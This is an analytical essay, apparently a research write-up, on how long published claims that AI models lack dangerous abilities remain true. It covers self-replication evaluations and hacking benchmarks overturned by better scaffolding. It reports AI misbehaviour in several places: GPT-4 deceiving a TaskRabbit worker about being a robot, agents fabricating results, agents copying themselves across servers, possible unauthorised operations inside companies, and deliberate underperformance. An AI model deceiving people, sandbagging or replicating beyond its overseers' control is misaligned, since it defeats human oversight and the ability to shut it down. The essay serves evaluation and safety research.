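# How long claims that AI models cannot do dangerous tasks stay true

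## What it means to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and they have justified many releases by reporting that the model lacked them. An incapability claim is a published statement that a model, or all current models, cannot do a specified dangerous task. Companies, government institutes and academics have made such claims about helping a novice build a biological weapon, breaking into defended networks, automating AI research and surviving on the internet without human help. Because models improve fast, a claim that was accurate when published can be wrong a few months later.

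In June 2026, Anthropic published a fairly typical claim when it judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 had not reached a capability threshold called CB-2. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological abilities. CB-1 concerns making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, so the claim justified running the model with the CB-1 safeguards and without any further safeguards that CB-2 would have required. Anthropic added that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

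Anthropic reached the same verdict in November 2026 about the successor model, Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it. In one exercise, expert teams wrote reports with the model's help, and graders gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers cannot tell whether a 5 would have changed the verdict. When a developer doesn't state what result would overturn its claim, it is hard to tell when the claim stops being true, and therefore how long it lasted.

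### The inability argument and its six premises

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The method comes from industries such as energy and transport. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics in those industries argued that following design rules did not make firms think hard enough about whether their systems were safe. Under a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

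An inability argument is a safety case based on the system being too weak to cause the harm, even with no safeguards. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) compare the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying the diamond is safe wherever it is kept because the robber is an infant. They call it a control argument when the diamond is safe only as long as a jail holds the robber.

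Most companies never wrote the inability argument out. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, said in early 2025 that AI companies relied on it implicitly whenever they pointed to low benchmark scores, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. The full version given by Clymer and colleagues has six premises, all of which must hold. The "red team" in them is a group of testers who act as attackers.

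1. The red team has identified the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause the harm. A route that nobody thought of breaks this premise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on an earlier Google DeepMind safety case, lists as an open weakness that an AI system may use strategies with no human counterpart.

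2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safer test tasks chosen so that a system failing them should also fail the dangerous task. Setting up an account on an online job marketplace, for instance, can stand in for earning money and surviving on the internet. The premise breaks if a system fails the proxy and manages the real thing anyway, or if the harm takes less skill than the proxy measures.

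3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task done correctly. A clear success breaks this one. It is also the only premise that a test score checks directly.

4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do. The general name for this work is elicitation: the effort to draw out the most a model can do, by prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. It can fail in several ways. The examples may show one method when the system could have succeeded by another, there may be too few of them, the training run may go wrong, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist.

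5. The system stays incapable of the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or as people modify it.

6. The red team is about as good as the users, and as the system, at finding harmful strategies. Users can break this premise by building better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task.

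An outside review of a real safety case shows how the premise about proxy tasks can fail. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because doing so would take the stealth of a top human and tests showed that the model lacked it. The six reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), looked for severe harms that had needed no stealth. They found one at the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software deployment in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Even if the model's low stealth scores were accurate, they would not have ruled out this sort of damage.

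The premise about the deployment window contains a time limit. Clymer and colleagues define the window as the period during which the system operates in its setting. Under their definition, a safety case shows that the chance of catastrophe within that period stays below some figure, such as 0.1%. To extend the window, a developer would have to get the system reassessed, much as firms in other industries have to renew their certificates. By these definitions, an inability argument that doesn't specify a window is incomplete.

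The claim can become false within the window it covers if the model learns or somebody changes it. A model that keeps training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors could pick up steps it did not know before. Changing a model is easy when the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer can monitor the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but only if the weights are secure, since nobody can recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. The developer can also forecast the improvement and allow for it in the claim. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus some additional training, and that requires a new safety case once those allowances run out, even if that takes only four months.

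The reviewers of the DeepMind case asked for a stated duration with a justification. They noted that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains a rather generous rule about time. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models built before the next regular test will too. The reviewers worried that some of the abilities in question also make for a better product. A model that understands its own situation is more useful to customers, so the developer is deliberately working towards an ability that would make the claim false.

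### From risk model to score

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the objective that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down until it reaches something a test can measure.

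They begin with a risk model, which names an attacker, a type of attack and a target. They pick the easiest harmful scenario they can find, reasoning that a system unable to help with that one is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks, and the target is critical national infrastructure such as a water supply. They worry that the AI system could raise this person's skills to those of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

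Nobody can safely test that on a real water supply. As a proxy, the template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set covers finding software flaws and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators also need human baselines, ideally from experiments in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises with only internet search.

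Then they run the AI system on its own, with a human giving hints, or as an assistant to human participants. Before accepting a low score, they should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort barely raises the score. The claim at the bottom of the structure is roughly that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding exercises. All of the developer's claims about national infrastructure depend on that comparison.

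Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the system does badly on, and paid participants may lack the determination of real attackers. Wholly new kinds of attack do not fit the template, so it relies on monitoring after release for those. They also acknowledge that their claims are all-or-nothing, whereas developers would in practice hold them with varying confidence. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the exercises or the threshold then start to matter.

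Saying how near a model is to being able to do a task requires a scale. For work with computers, the most widely used scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success) and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person who is new to the project two hours. The model usually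 finishes much faster, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

The measure has limits that matter for incapability claims. METR (2026) put the error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer than on software tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

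### Three kinds of claim

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research and was not close to replacing the company's own researchers and engineers. This is a claim about one model as tested. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat everything else, including scaffolding, as background conditions. On this view, Opus 5 remains the same model under better conditions, so if someone finds that it can do more under them than Anthropic thought, the claim was wrong from the start. A newer model has different parameters and is therefore a different model, so the claim about Opus 5 would be no less true if a successor automated AI research next year.

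Some developers do not make clear which system their claim covers. The reviewers of the DeepMind case could not determine whether "the model" meant the bare language model or the model together with its scaffolding, long-term memory and tools. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* rates the same gap as serious, because scaffolding, tools and memory might add stealth that the tested model did not have. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by restricting the claim to the exact set-up tested. Results with a better scaffold could then never refute the claim, but it would be of little use, because a decision to release a model requires a claim about the conditions that users will create.

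Claims about all current models work differently. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested that current AI systems could not develop biological weapons autonomously, or profitably survive and replicate on the internet. People keep citing such claims in the present tense, so the claims come to cover each new model, even though "current" literally meant March 2024. Once one of those models does the task, the claim is false for anyone who relies on it today, even if it was right when written.

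A broader claim covers all models up to a stated date, including models that do not exist yet. DeepMind's assumption about everything built before the next regular test is an example, with the test as the date. A newer model that appears by the stated date can refute such a claim, however the claim is interpreted.

In practice, people confuse these kinds of claims. When a company says that its strongest model cannot do something, readers reasonably conclude that its weaker models cannot either, and the statement soon circulates as a fact about AI in general. The date a claim stopped being true has to be judged by the claim's original wording, because otherwise every claim about a single model would seem to fail as soon as a better one came out.

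### How a claim ends

A claim can end in four ways, and they carry quite different lessons about the people who made it.

| Ending | What happens | What follows about the claim when published |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned | Someone shows that the same model can do the task | It was false |
| Overtaken | A later model does what the claim denied of current models, or of models up to a date | It may well have been true |
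| Withdrawn | The developer or evaluator will no longer vouch for it, with no proof that it was false | Unknown |
| Unsupported | Models pass so much of the test that it can no longer back the claim | Unknown, and the evidence for it has lost its force |

Claims are usually overturned when someone builds better scaffolding around an existing model, as happened several times in 2024. A claim can also lose its support without being overturned, as an example from biology shows. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, in July 2024. Transformer reported that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the test's questions about correcting errors in lab instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. That score does not mean o1-preview was dangerous, but a developer could no longer cite low scores on those questions as evidence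 that it wasn't.

Of the ways a claim can end, withdrawal is the hardest to recognise, because companies seldom say they are withdrawing a claim. Anthropic did something similar in September 2026, with a claim about risk rather than ability. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. The company was no longer willing to stand behind the older estimate, although nobody had proved it wrong.

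A claim's lifetime runs from its publication to the first public evidence of any of these endings. If a claim meets two of them, the earlier one counts. An overturned claim was never true, so its lifetime measures how long the mistake went unnoticed, whereas the lifetime of an overtaken claim is closer to how long the claim stayed true. Averaging the two kinds of lifetime would mix different quantities.

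Public evidence also tends to come late. Developers test models internally before anyone outside sees them, and METR notes that it can publish a measurement significantly later than it began it. Lifetimes dated from public evidence will therefore overstate how long claims held, by weeks or sometimes months. The alternative would be to guess when an ability first existed inside a company, and for most claims there is no basis for such a guess.

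### Two hard cases

Suppose a model breaks into a test network once in a hundred attempts. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it lacks the ability to do so, because they require that a model would *reliably* succeed if it "tried" (a word they use without assuming that models are agents). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training affects reasoning, divides tasks by the model's probability of success into practically impossible, reliably solvable and in between. A rate of one in a hundred falls in between, so this classification does not determine whether the model has the ability.

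An attacker has little reason to care about reliability on a single attempt. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Software can run 300 attempts without supervision, and a successful break-in is easy to recognise. A 1% success rate is therefore enough to overturn a claim that a model "cannot" hack. The same rate means much less for pathogen recipes, because each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory and a novice with a hundred recipes has no good way of knowing which one is right.

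The assumption that attempts are independent also needs checking. METR examined the results of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an average of 1% over a hundred different tasks might come from one task that the model always completes and 99 that it never does, and retrying would not help with those 99. The sensible test is whether repeated attempts, within the budget of the attacker the claim concerns, would make success on the dangerous task likely. Evidence that disproves a claim that a model "cannot" do something can still be consistent with a claim that it "cannot reliably" do it.

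The other hard case is a model that succeeds only when an expert helps it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. In their example, a model that cannot create malware might still help inexperienced programmers create it. But if a virologist has to correct the model at every difficult step, their joint success is almost no evidence of what the model would do for a novice.

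Whether an expert's success with the model refutes a claim depends on whom the claim covers. The success does not refute a claim that the model cannot do the task alone. Nor does it refute a claim that the model cannot help novices, unless the expert supplied only what a novice could have found elsewhere. It refutes a claim that the model gives experts no meaningful help only if experts with the model do better than similar experts without it, which is why the AISI template requires human baselines. Anthropic's June 2026 statement on Mythos 5 relies on this sort of distinction, since the company held that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers and still fell short of CB-2.

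### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish lower bounds on a model's ability but never upper bounds. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out, and no principled method exists for telling which. The paper cites a new scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one class of software flaw from 5% to 71% on a single attempt. A model might also learn a missing skill from material that a user gives it during the task. If this argument is right, every claim that a model cannot do something dangerous means only that testers tried to get it to do so and failed.

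Defenders of inability arguments have two replies. The first is to fine-tune the model. If testers train a model on correct demonstrations of a task and it still cannot do the task, Clymer and colleagues regard that as strong evidence of inability, at least for the methods in the demonstrations. Fine-tuning also addresses much of the worry that a model might deliberately underperform. The second reply is to keep a wide margin. The margin is how many times greater the measured ability would have to be before the claim failed. Nobody seriously thinks that the right scaffold would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, capable of causing a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues use cautious thresholds for the same purpose. If evaluators set the threshold low enough, an undiscovered improvement in scaffolding will not be enough to make the model dangerous.

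I think the fine-tuning reply is the weaker of the two, based on evidence that both sides accept. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can only train a model on demonstrations they have, and they have none for a type of attack that no human has yet discovered. Goemans and colleagues concede that a nation state may own a private collection of software flaws and could fine-tune a stolen or published model better than any evaluator.

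Margins hold up better against this objection, particularly for misuse, where the bound only has to cover what human attackers could get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle stay ahead of attackers, given better access and secure weights. They are much less hopeful about a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had managed to elicit. The objection therefore rules out certainty and seriously weakens claims about autonomous systems, but it still allows a reasonable bound on how much a weak model can help a criminal.

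The margin needed depends partly on the measurement error. If a model has a measured time horizon of five hours and the dangerous task would need a horizon of 40 hours, the margin is a factor of eight. With METR's historical error of a factor of two, the true margin could be as low as four, and any gains from a better scaffold or a few months of progress would have to be smaller than that. If the measured horizon were 25 hours, the apparent margin would be 1.6, which is less than the measurement error, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

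## 2023 to 2025: claims that models could not copy and sustain themselves

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stated that the model probably could not sustain itself on the internet without human help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested early versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC found them ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Since then, models have become good at copying themselves and fairly good at simplified tasks that involve acquiring resources. Nobody has yet shown a model that could keep running while competent people tried to stop it.

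ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this set-up, running on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs.

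In the best-known result, GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) after denying that it was a robot. This is weaker evidence of autonomy than it sounds, because the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring a worker (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026, citing ARC's full report).

OpenAI disclosed that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that was released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge what the released GPT-4 could do. In terms of the six premises of an inability argument, ARC had shown that the model failed the proxy tasks, but had no evidence that it would still have failed after fine-tuning.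 Strictly speaking, the claim was also about versions that the public never used.

### Twelve tasks in 2023

METR published a fuller account on 1 August 2023, according to the post list on LessWrong's *METR (org)* page. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called the dangerous ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can, without help, make money, buy computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition does not include stealing its weights from the developer, because METR wanted a bound on the risk that would still hold if somebody had already leaked them.

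The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and gave each the same 12 tasks. When a model refused, a human replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the model continue, so the results reflect what the agents could do regardless of refusals.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed three more. All four found a password in a file system. The best one also made a phone call through an online service, listed the most-read BBC articles and looked up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing GPT-J, a small open-source model, on a cloud server. The agents got stuck in loops, invented results and lost track of passwords. When the Claude agent had to make sure that the program it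 ran on would always restart after a failure, it wrote a command that would have shut the program down.

METR had chosen tasks that it thought were easier than replicating in the wild, and it concluded from the agents' failures on these tasks that they were "far from capable" of replicating. The gap between the agents' abilities and those needed to replicate was evidently wide, although nobody quantified it.

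Kinniment and colleagues were careful not to extend the claim to later models. They warned that their tests gave no good assurance about a next generation with, say, 100 times the effective computing power, unless somebody also tested it during training. They expected scaffolding to improve quickly. They had also seen a possible effect of fine-tuning, since the released GPT-4 completed a few tasks that the pre-release version had failed. OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless, which has nothing to do with replication. The METR team made no forecast of when a model would succeed. (Google DeepMind did commission forecasts for its March 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, alongside its own tests of whether Gemini 1.0 could proliferate.)

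### A copy on a machine that somebody provides

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems could already replicate themselves. In the group's 2025 follow-up, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 70% of attempts. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the researchers had given the model direct access to the machine it was to copy itself to.

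This was only one of the four parts of the dangerous task as METR defines it. The model did not have to earn money, find a computer or pay for one, and nobody was trying to remove the copy. Other definitions are less demanding. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts it as self-replication when an agent deploys a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, and a copy on a borrowed machine seems to meet that definition.

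The Fudan result still matters under the stricter definition. In 2023, none of METR's agents could install even GPT-J on a cloud server, although they were given an account. By the end of 2024, it was no longer true that current models could not set up a copy of themselves. METR's definition allows a model to have access to its own weights, so that access does not undermine the result. The experiment could not show that a model could obtain a machine or keep it.

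Headlines about "self-replication" are hard to compare because researchers use the word for tasks of very different difficulty. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that runs in a controlled command line, found that eight leading models completed 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) studied models that reproduce by training a child model, among other ways. Small language models could do this, but for a large model to replicate by teaching its offspring remained "technically and economically infeasible". By then, large models had been copying weights between machines for months. Both findings can be right, since copying a file takes far fewer resources than training a new model. We can't date the end of a claim that models "cannot self-replicate" without knowing which of these it refers to.

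### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2025, covers much of what the Fudan experiment left out. It divides replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, deploying them on a computer and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families.

That score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with only a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach it. Allowing ten attempts is too generous for a step such as passing a bank's identity check, where a failed attempt could get the account blocked.

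The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The early 2023 figure supports what ARC and METR had reported that year, because a different organisation later tested models from the same period on different tasks.

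A model can do fairly well on each step of replication and still be unlikely to complete them all. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and failures were independent, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. Uneven rates with the same average would lower that figure, and the actual rates were uneven. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access to them. It judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to remain undetected throughout. It had seen no model try to replicate without being prompted.

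The institute's finding that models struggled to replicate onto a computer seems to conflict with the Fudan group's 70% success rate on a very similar task. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the group's 2025 paper with RepliBench in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies. They concluded that the two pointed in opposite directions and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". The results probably differ because the institute's tasks were harder, in which case they conflict less than the rating suggests. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

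### The whole sequence in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published the first test in which models had to get into a machine and then copy a model onto it, without help between the two steps. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The group ran more than 1,000 experiments. The rates here exclude runs in which the model refused.

The Claude and GPT models in the test run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure only the skills needed for self-replication. The results for three generations of Claude, with 36 or 37 runs each, also show where runs failed.

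| Model | Released | Got into the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Opus 4 could already break into the test machine every time. Nearly all of the later improvement came from moving the weights and getting the copy to run, the steps where the UK AI Security Institute had found models weakest in 2025. Within months, this improvement had greatly weakened one of the institute's two reasons for thinking replication unlikely. The other reason, that test tasks are simpler than the real world, still applied.

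OpenAI's models followed a similar path some months later. GPT-5, from August 2025, got into the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its runs. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36, or 33%. GPT-5's result does not prove that it was incapable of the task, because a model with a true success rate of 6% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 47 runs. The researchers also had not tuned their prompts and scaffolding to any particular model, so these rates are not upper bounds.

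The open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single high-end chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started it once on a server in Canada. In two hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy starting the next. No human intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

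After this result, the claim that current models cannot carry out the steps in sequence no longer holds. The result does not overturn the claim about GPT-4, because nobody has shown that GPT-4 could have done any of this. It also does not quite contradict the broader statement by Clymer and colleagues, in March 2024, that current AI systems could not profitably survive and replicate on the internet, because the Palisade agents did not have to make a profit and their survival was never at risk.

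### Surviving people who want to shut it down

The targets in the Palisade test were easy. Each had a single known type of flaw and none of the defences a company would normally run, such as firewalls and intrusion detection. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it was powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, because few servers on the internet have the necessary chips.

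A population of copies also grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. When the researchers set a copy that an agent had made on a new target, it replicated in 10 of 114 runs, or 9%. At that rate, a copy would need about 11 attempts to replace itself. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take as long, 11 attempts would take about six to eleven hours.

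It is unclear whether a copy would have that long. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be enough, but that figure describes ordinary intrusions. An organisation might notice sooner if its most expensive computers suddenly started running someone else's model. The success rate would also be lower than 9% against defended machines, perhaps much lower. The experiment did not estimate how quickly a copy would be detected or the success rate against defended machines, and the claim that models could not sustain themselves depends on both.

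Few tests have included any opposition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a scenario in February 2026 in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services that an agent has deployed, to reclaim resources. This is closer to the real problem than an empty test network, but the process runs on a schedule and does not investigate, call for help or change its methods as people do.

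The most direct evidence that shutdown would work comes from METR, and it concerns a slightly different situation. METR examined AI agents working inside leading companies in February and March 2026. As BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue* summarises its conclusions, these agents had the means to start a small unauthorised operation on company computers, but it would probably have failed once people actively investigated or began shutting systems down. The agents could not keep an operation going after detection. A company can search and switch off its own machines, though, which nobody can do for computers scattered across several countries and owned by strangers. METR's conclusion therefore says less about an open-weight model that is already loose. (METR had also judged in 2025, as METR recalled that November, that incremental successors to GPT-5 were unlikely to pose a risk of rogue replication.)

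Testing may never provide better evidence, because no responsible researcher can release a self-copying agent onto the internet to find out whether the authorities can remove it. Uuk and colleagues argue more generally that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, which limits the evidence without showing that the abilities are absent. The claim that models cannot survive determined opposition could therefore go unrefuted for years after it became false, so the lack of a counterexample is poor support for it.

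The companies also have less reason to keep checking. Anthropic's framework originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the framework's thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026, according to Air and colleagues, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Both companies loosened the requirement while models were learning to do the steps involved in replication.

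In December 2026, the main evidence for the shutdown claim is METR's examination of agents from about nine months earlier. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, also a gap of nine months, the share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% to 81%.

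## 2024: claims overturned by better scaffolding on existing models

Most of the progress on self-replication came with newer models. In hacking, some claims published in 2024 failed within months because other researchers built better scaffolding around the same models. The clearest case began on 18 April 2024, when *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could find and exploit software flaws.

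The team at Meta wrote generators that produced small programs, each containing a flaw, and asked the model for an input that would trigger it. Most of the programs were random, so a model could not have memorised the answers. On one group of tests, about buffer overflows (where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for an input), the best model scored 0.05, with 1.0 meaning complete success. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that no model did very well, and that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

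### The same model with a debugger

Glazunov and Brand (2024), researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single answer, without writing out any reasoning. Human researchers form a guess, test it and try again. Glazunov and Brand's framework, Naptime, let a model do the same. It provided a code browser, a debugger for watching the program run and a Python tool for exact calculations, with up to 16 steps per attempt. An automatic check showed whether an attempt had worked, so the researchers could run several independent attempts and count a test as solved if any of them succeeded.

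The score labeled "GPT-4" in Meta's charts came from GPT-4 Turbo, according to a footnote, because GPT-4 could not return answers in the required format. Glazunov and Brand also used GPT-4 Turbo. They reran Meta's original prompt and got nearly the same scores as Meta, so the results below can't be due to an unannounced improvement in the model between April and June.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
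|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| The same with better crash detection, 1 attempt | not run | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Nearly all the improvement on the buffer overflow tests came from the scaffolding. Repeating Meta's prompt 20 times raised the score to 0.20, but every success earned only half marks, so no model fully solved any test. GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime solved all of the tests within ten attempts.

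The other result is weaker than Google's summary suggested. Google reported a rise in the top score from 0.24 to 0.76, but the 0.24 came from a different model. GPT-4 Turbo's own score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, partly because of a tool that detected crashes more reliably. With that tool, Naptime barely helped on a single attempt (0.36 against 0.32) but helped a lot over 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand also found that some of the programs had an easy solution Meta had not intended. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 over 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.32 without it.

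Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates the Naptime post to 20 June 2024. Meta's statement that no model did very well on its tests had therefore lasted 63 days before Naptime overturned it, at least for buffer overflows. Barnett and Thiergart cite this result in their argument about upper bounds. Naptime involved no fine-tuning, so even its scores may understate what the models could do.

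The second half of Meta's conclusion, that models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence, held. Glazunov and Brand agreed with it, writing that "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools could meaningfully affect the daily work of security researchers. Every test contains a flaw and an obvious place to put the input, whereas much of the work on real software is finding where to look.

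Meta's team had written in advance that a model that solved these tests reliably would have made a significant breakthrough. GPT-4 Turbo then solved one group of them reliably, but the people who got it to do so called the result "admittedly rather basic". So a low score did not show that a model was unable to exploit flaws, nor a high score that it was dangerous. Meta kept using tests of this kind, and in August 2024 *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reported that the company's new model, Llama 3 405B, beat the models it was compared with on exploitation but had no breakthrough ability.

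### The first flaw in real software

In early October 2024, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, cast doubt on Google's own cautious statement by finding an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Glazunov and Brand had already tested in June.

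The team had narrowed the search considerably by giving the agent recent changes to SQLite's code, after a person had removed the trivial ones, and asking it to look for related problems that remained. Still, the usual automated method, fuzzing, had missed this flaw. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. The team used 150 hours of processor time trying to rediscover the flaw this way and failed, but it thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

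*From Naptime to Big Sleep*, by the software developer Willison, dates the announcement to 1 November 2024, 134 days after the Naptime post. The June statement was still defensible on that date, because finding one flaw does not meaningfully affect anybody's daily work. But many people would read the statement as a stronger claim, that models could not find flaws in real software, and that claim was no longer true. In 2025, Google's *A summer of security* reported that Big Sleep had found several more flaws.

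### High-school hacking exercises

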